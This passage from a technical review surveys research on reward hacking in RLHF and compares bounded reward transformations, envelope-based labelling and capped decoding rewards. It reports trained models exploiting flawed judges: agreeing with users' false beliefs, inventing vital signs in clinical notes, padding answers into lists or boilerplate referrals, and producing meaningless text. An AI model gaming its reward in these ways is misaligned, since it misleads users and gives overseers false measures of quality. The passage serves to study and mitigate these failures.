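To correct the judge, experts have to label outputs that π0 rarely produces. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose drawing them from an "envelope" distribution. They assume that the true reward and the corrected one each differ from the judge's scores by an amount that varies by at most S across outputs and has a standard deviation of at most M under the model optimized against the judge.

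For each output, the envelope takes the highest probability that any reward within these limits could give it after training. Rescaling these values so that they sum to 1 gives the distribution to sample from. If s is the output's probability under the judge-optimized model and M is at least S/2, the value before rescaling is

s / (s + (1−s)·exp(−S/β)).

With S/β = 4.6, an output's probability rises from 0.1% to 9%, or from 50% to 99%. Rare outputs gain far more in relative terms, so the labels also cover outputs that a somewhat different reward would have favoured.

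The justification again depends on a density ratio. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the model trained on the corrected reward falls short of the true optimum by at most

D·V/(2β).

V is the variance of the remaining error on the labelling distribution. D is the largest density ratio between that distribution and the optimum for any mixture of the corrected and true rewards. D depends on the unknown true reward, so the envelope minimizes the largest D over all rewards within the assumed limits.

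One experiment tested the method on trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief and the model can give only the correct answer or the user's. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, so the ideal tilt at β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate stayed above 33%, because almost all of those answers were correct. With 256 labels from the envelope, it fell to 2.1%. The tilt was calculated exactly, so training error can't explain the difference.

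Their other experiment trained a model to write clinical notes for a judge that rewarded documented vital signs, such as blood pressure. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs. A language model revised the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes. After training, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

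A reference score for overall quality, also from a language model, fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with the original model's notes and rose to 0.658 with the envelope's. Envelope labels prevented the drop in quality but hardly improved the notes. No physician checked the results.

The assumed limits S and M are hard to verify for an unbounded reward. If the true, judged and corrected rewards all lie within the same interval of width R, then S = 2R and M = R always suffice. Drawing from the envelope by rejection sampling can then take a lot of compute, because the guaranteed acceptance rate is only exp(−2R/β), or about one proposal in 3,000 at R = 1 and β = 0.25. This remedy therefore also takes less compute when R/β is small.

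## What happened when bounded rewards were used in training?

Models trained on bounded rewards have often turned out better than models trained on raw scores, even though bounding discards information. Fu and colleagues compared several reward transformations on Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used the result as both the starting point for PPO and π0. They then ran PPO at β = 0.005 for one pass over about 33,000 examples. Their reward model picked the preferred response in only about 70% of test pairs, so it made many mistakes that PPO could exploit.

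Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each trained model with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions. It also scored the models from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The AlpacaEval win rates below adjust for response length.

| Training reward | Win rate over the starting model | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 | 899 |
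| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |
| Min-max scaling by running extremes | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Average of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference at 85th percentile | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Running standardization | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipping to a running window | 0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |

Two methods that change how the reward model is built also ended at 0%. One was meant to remove length bias, and the other to keep the model's scores small. With the raw score, the proxy reward kept rising while the responses became useless. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the model produced a string of technical and cosmic terms with almost no meaning.

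The table shows each run's final result, which may be far from its best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. The training reward also levels off during this period, which developers can use as a signal to stop. When Fu and colleagues continued the three best runs for a second pass over the data, the win rate stayed high with the sigmoid but fell with min-max scaling and WARM.

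All the runs used the same β, but the KL penalty did not constrain them equally. If the scores on a prompt are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, then at β = 0.005 the optimum for the raw score has a KL divergence from π0 of 20,000, compared with about 10 for the centred sigmoid. The raw score would need a β of about 0.23 for its optimum to be as close to π0. The raw run therefore had practically no KL penalty, and its failure is weak evidence of how raw scores perform with a sensible β.

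In a separate experiment with the raw score, Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. A fixed ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. A developer can therefore get at least part of the benefit of bounding the reward by raising β instead.

### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues compared the raw score with the centred sigmoid on four models, using Anthropic's helpfulness data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. They trained with PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), which use a trained critic, and with GRPO, which does not.

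| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | raw declines after 10,000 steps; sigmoid keeps improving | raw ends at 40%, sigmoid near 74% | both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | raw falls to zero; sigmoid stable | raw falls from about 50% to zero; sigmoid improves slightly | both decline slightly late in training |
| Llama 3.1 8B | raw collapses; sigmoid stays above 60% | both stable | raw falls from 68% to 52%; sigmoid ends near 62% |
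| Qwen3-4B-Base | both improve | both stable, with little improvement | raw ends at 84%, sigmoid at 81% |

The percentages are win rates over the starting model. To check the judge, GPT-5-nano, two authors rated 200 comparisons from the PPO runs with the sigmoid on Gemma2-2B. They gave the trained model win rates of 70% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%, although each agreed with the judge on only about 75% of individual comparisons.

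The sigmoid helped most where training on the raw reward collapsed, and it made no clear difference on Qwen3-4B. Bounding wasn't necessary for good results on these data. DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs and has no separate reward to bound, reached about 74% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 62% for the sigmoid under GRPO. DPO also had the best final win rate on Gemma2-9B in the comparisons with A2C and GRPO.

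### Log-sigmoid rewards at equal KL

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues had earlier found clear gains from the log-sigmoid, although it did poorly in the comparison by Fu and colleagues. Wang's team trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, with PPO for 20,000 steps on either helpfulness or harmlessness. They repeated this at several values of β, which let them compare the raw and transformed rewards at equal KL divergence.

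Two models judged the responses. One was a larger reward model that PPO never trained against, and the other was a larger PaLM 2 model prompted to choose between responses. Both judges gave the log-sigmoid the higher win rate at every KL tested. The first judge learned from the same preference data as the training reward, so it may share some of that reward's errors, but the second judge's agreement makes this less of a concern.

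Models trained on raw reward scores also learned two shortcuts. Those trained for helpfulness increasingly formatted their answers as lists. Those trained for harmlessness increasingly told users to talk to a therapist, doctor, lawyer or other professional, and gave similar replies to different questions as the KL rose. Both shortcuts were much less common when the scores were transformed with a log-sigmoid.

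At about the same KL, training on the log-sigmoid also produced fewer responses with very high scores and fewer with very low ones than training on the raw score. Training on the raw score can raise the average by pushing scores on a few prompts to extremes, while the log-sigmoid shifts more of the change to prompts where the model still does badly.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together and counted a response as a success if it beat π0's median on both. Training on the sum of log-sigmoids had a higher success rate than training on the best weighted sum of raw scores. At low KL, where reward hacking was rare, the gain came mainly from balancing the two goals. At high KL, reward hacking lowered the raw sum's success rate, and the gap widened.

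### Why the log-sigmoid did worse later

The difference in β is the most likely explanation. Fu and colleagues used 0.005, a quarter of the lowest value in Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' helpfulness runs with the log-sigmoid, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also matched runs by KL, while Fu and colleagues kept β fixed. At a fixed β, the log-sigmoid pushes the policy harder than the sigmoid does because its slope is steeper. If scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, its slope is about 3.6 times the sigmoid's at π0's average score and about 1.7 times far above it.

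The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit. A response 10 points below the reference gets a reward of about −10, compared with almost 0 from the sigmoid. If large rewards of either sign disturb the critic, the log-sigmoid prevents only the large positive ones. Neither group trained with both transformations over the same range of KL, which would distinguish between these explanations.

The log-sigmoid's win rate also makes its result look worse than it was. Its MT-Bench score was higher than the starting model's and close to min-max scaling's. Its responses were much longer than those of the better methods, and adjusting for length lowered its win rate from 53.8% to 47.6%.

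### Choosing the reference score

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the two steps of their method separately. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference gave worse results than the raw score.

A fixed reference of zero fails because typical scores differ between prompts. Suppose the responses to a prompt score around 6. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid are both nearly flat there, with slopes of about 0.0025, so training hardly improves the responses even if they are poor for that prompt. If the responses score around −6, the log-sigmoid has a slope of almost 1 and acts like the raw score. The sigmoid is nearly flat there too, so training with it also stalls when the reference is too high.

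Fu and colleagues found that centring improved the win rate for both the sigmoid and the similar tanh function. They also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the centred score. Its slope at x = 0 is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid. With this function, the win rate was low early in training, and reward hacking followed later. The function is steepest at x = 3, so it gave the strongest incentive to raise the score well inside the range where their reward model's scores no longer tracked quality.

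With several goals, the reference rewards also determine how much weight each goal gets. Lowering one goal's reference makes its reward flatten sooner, which leaves more of the training signal for the others. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used the median rewards of π0's samples as references when choosing among samples, but raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for training.

### Steadier value estimates

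Fu and colleagues think that critic stability explains much of the sigmoid's benefit. The critic learns to predict the final reward from a partial response, and training reinforces tokens that lead to a higher reward than predicted. Because the critic minimizes squared error, extreme rewards dominate what it learns. If it predicts a reward of 5 and the actual reward is 40, the squared error is 1,225. If both are between 0 and 1, the squared error can't exceed 1. Bad predictions lead to badly scaled updates, which can damage the policy within a few hundred steps.

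Their critic's loss was steadier with the sigmoid than with the raw score. The table above also partly fits the explanation, since the worst collapses happened under PPO and A2C. But Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit, because it remained stable under A2C, which has a critic, and showed clear reward hacking under GRPO, which has no critic.

GRPO's normalization may be another reason for the small effect there. Suppose five responses to a prompt score 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 points above the reference. Their sigmoid rewards all lie between 0.993 and 0.9991. GRPO normalizes these rewards to values between −1.7 and 1.1, while the raw scores would normalize to values between −1.4 and 1.4. So GRPO restores most of the pressure that the sigmoid was meant to remove.

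### Gradients that vanish on the flat part

A flat reward slows training because the policy can learn only from differences in reward. The gradient of the average reward is the covariance, over the model's responses, between the reward and ∇log π(y), the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its length is at most

sd(r)·√G,

where sd(r) is the standard deviation of the reward and G is the average squared length of ∇log π. If all responses earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is nearly zero, even if the model could still improve a lot. Razin and colleagues' result on low reward variance concerns the same problem over a whole training run.

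For example, if the scores of the current model's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and their average equals the reference, the sigmoid rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the average is instead 5 points above the reference, the standard deviation of the rewards falls to about 0.013, which lowers the limit on the gradient by a factor of 16.

The PPO code of Fu and colleagues partly offsets this by rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size. This would restore the signal if it shrank equally for every prompt, but some prompts are usually further along than others, so the rescaling gives more weight in the update to those with room for improvement. The advantages also include the KL penalty, which makes up a larger share of the update as the differences in reward shrink.

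A sigmoid can therefore protect a model in a finite run even if the optimum is extreme. At β = 0.005, the optimum favours a response 7 points above the reference over one 5 points above it by a factor of about 3, before averaging over references. But the gradient towards that optimum is weak, so the run may end before the model reaches it. This protection depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and a longer run would weaken it.

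### Training on quantile rewards

Matrenok and colleagues tested quantile rewards with their regression method, which has no critic. The closest comparison is with REBEL, which fits the difference between two responses' log density ratios to the difference in their raw rewards. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models per method and selected the best on validation data, so each method could use a β that suited it, unlike in the comparison by Fu and colleagues.

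| Starting model and data | Quantile rewards | Raw rewards (REBEL) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting models scored 18.1% and 27.2%. On LeetCode programming problems, quantile rewards raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, while REBEL reached 26.1%. Quantile rewards consistently did better, but raw rewards also improved every model, which supports the view that the near-zero win rates in the first table came mostly from a β that was far too low for raw scores.

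The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the quantiles, because REBEL also learns from pairs of responses instead of single ones. DPO and SimPO, two methods that learn only from preferences, matched quantile rewards on Mistral with UltraFeedback.

In preliminary experiments, log-quantile rewards did slightly worse than plain quantile rewards. Their optimal policies are almost identical at small β, but real runs rarely reach the optimum, so Matrenok and colleagues attribute such differences to the path that training takes.

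### Capping rewards during decoding

Wang, Lin and colleagues found that a bounded reward can also prevent reward hacking without any training. They used the decoding method ARGS with Qwen3-8B. At each step, ARGS uses a reward model to score the text that each of the most likely next tokens would produce. It adds 1/β times this score to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total.

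In one experiment, a guided model generated responses to 1,000 prompts at β of 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5, and GPT-4 compared 300 of them with responses from the unguided model. At β = 2, even uncapped rewards caused no reward hacking. As β fell, the uncapped version earned higher rewards, but its share of wins and ties dropped below 40%. Capping the reward for each token at 5 reduced the damage, and capping it at 2 prevented hacking at every β tested.

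The tighter cap may work by often preventing the reward from affecting which token is chosen. In the main experiments, which used the same model and dataset, complete responses from the unguided model had an average reward of 2.76. If candidate texts also often score above 2, the cap gives them equal rewards, and ARGS picks the token with the highest probability under Qwen3-8B.

The limit on density ratios is too loose to explain the cap's success, because limits on single tokens multiply over a response. For rewards between 0 and 2 at β = 0.5, the bound that Wang, Lin and colleagues prove allows a 128-token response to become about 10^222 times as likely. The bound also assumes that the decoder samples tokens at random, whereas their experiments always chose the highest-scoring token.

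Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested their smooth threshold with one reward model guiding the decoding and a different one grading the results. The threshold still scored higher than the raw reward in all three setups (3.40 against 3.20, −0.66 against −0.97, and −4.52 against −4.58). The third setup used the pair of reward models that disagreed more, choosing the same best response out of ten on only 20% of prompts.

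When random noise was added to the guiding reward, the raw reward's score fell from 3.23 to 3.14 in one setup, while the threshold's score barely changed. In another setup, the raw reward's score rose from 3.26 to 3.31. Noise shouldn't help, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

### Are these gains evidence for the cap?

In the experiments, bounded rewards often prevented visible failures, but the results give little support to the density-ratio guarantee. At β = 0.005, the centred sigmoid caps the density ratio at about 1.5 million even for Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, so the guarantee places no limit on a harm that had a one-in-a-million probability before training.

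The range cap also doesn't explain the differences in results. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the centred, uncentred and shifted sigmoids and min-max scaling all kept rewards between 0 and 1, so they had the same R/β. The centred sigmoid worked well, the uncentred one worked much worse, and the other two eventually allowed reward hacking.

In a cleaner example, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also used the combined rewards to pick the best of up to 191 samples, without any training. The log-sigmoid scores again beat the raw scores. Both versions had the same sample limit, so the gain must have come from ranking the responses better.

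Some of the failures the sigmoid prevented also have little to do with the optimum the guarantee describes. In the A2C run on Gemma2-2B, the raw proxy reward rose to 5.5 and then fell to 1.7. If the KL penalty stayed about the same, a drop of 3.8 points at β = 0.005 means that the policy's divergence from the optimum grew by 760. Training was failing to maximize its own objective, and a steadier critic would help with that whether or not the optimum is safe.

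None of the four studies measures how often a trained model produces a rare harmful output. Fu and colleagues measured win rates on 256 test prompts. Even if none of the 256 responses were harmful, the harm rate could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested their method on HarmfulQA, a set of malicious prompts, but reported the average reward. If one response in 10,000 scored 10 points lower than the rest, that average would fall by only 0.001.

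The measurements of lists and referrals to professionals come closest to measuring amplification, because they count a specific behaviour at different KL divergences. But a cap on amplification does little to limit behaviours that are already common. If π0 used lists in 10% of its responses, even a tenfold cap would allow lists in all of them.

To study length bias, Matrenok and colleagues took responses from the trained models and calculated β times each response's log density ratio. At the optimum for quantile rewards, this value can't exceed β·log(1/β), or about 0.0024 at β = 0.0003. Comparing the values with this limit would be a more general check, but they compared them with response length instead.

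A direct test would be practical for a behaviour that is uncommon but not extremely rare. Suppose π0 uses a harmless marker phrase in one response in 1,000, and the experimenter changes the reward model to score these responses highest. With quantile rewards at β = 0.05, the optimal policy has a KL of about 2 and uses the phrase in at most 2% of responses. With Gaussian raw scores and β chosen to give the same KL, the optimal policy would use it in about 14%. A thousand responses from each trained model would be enough to distinguish these rates and to show whether real training stays below the 2% cap.
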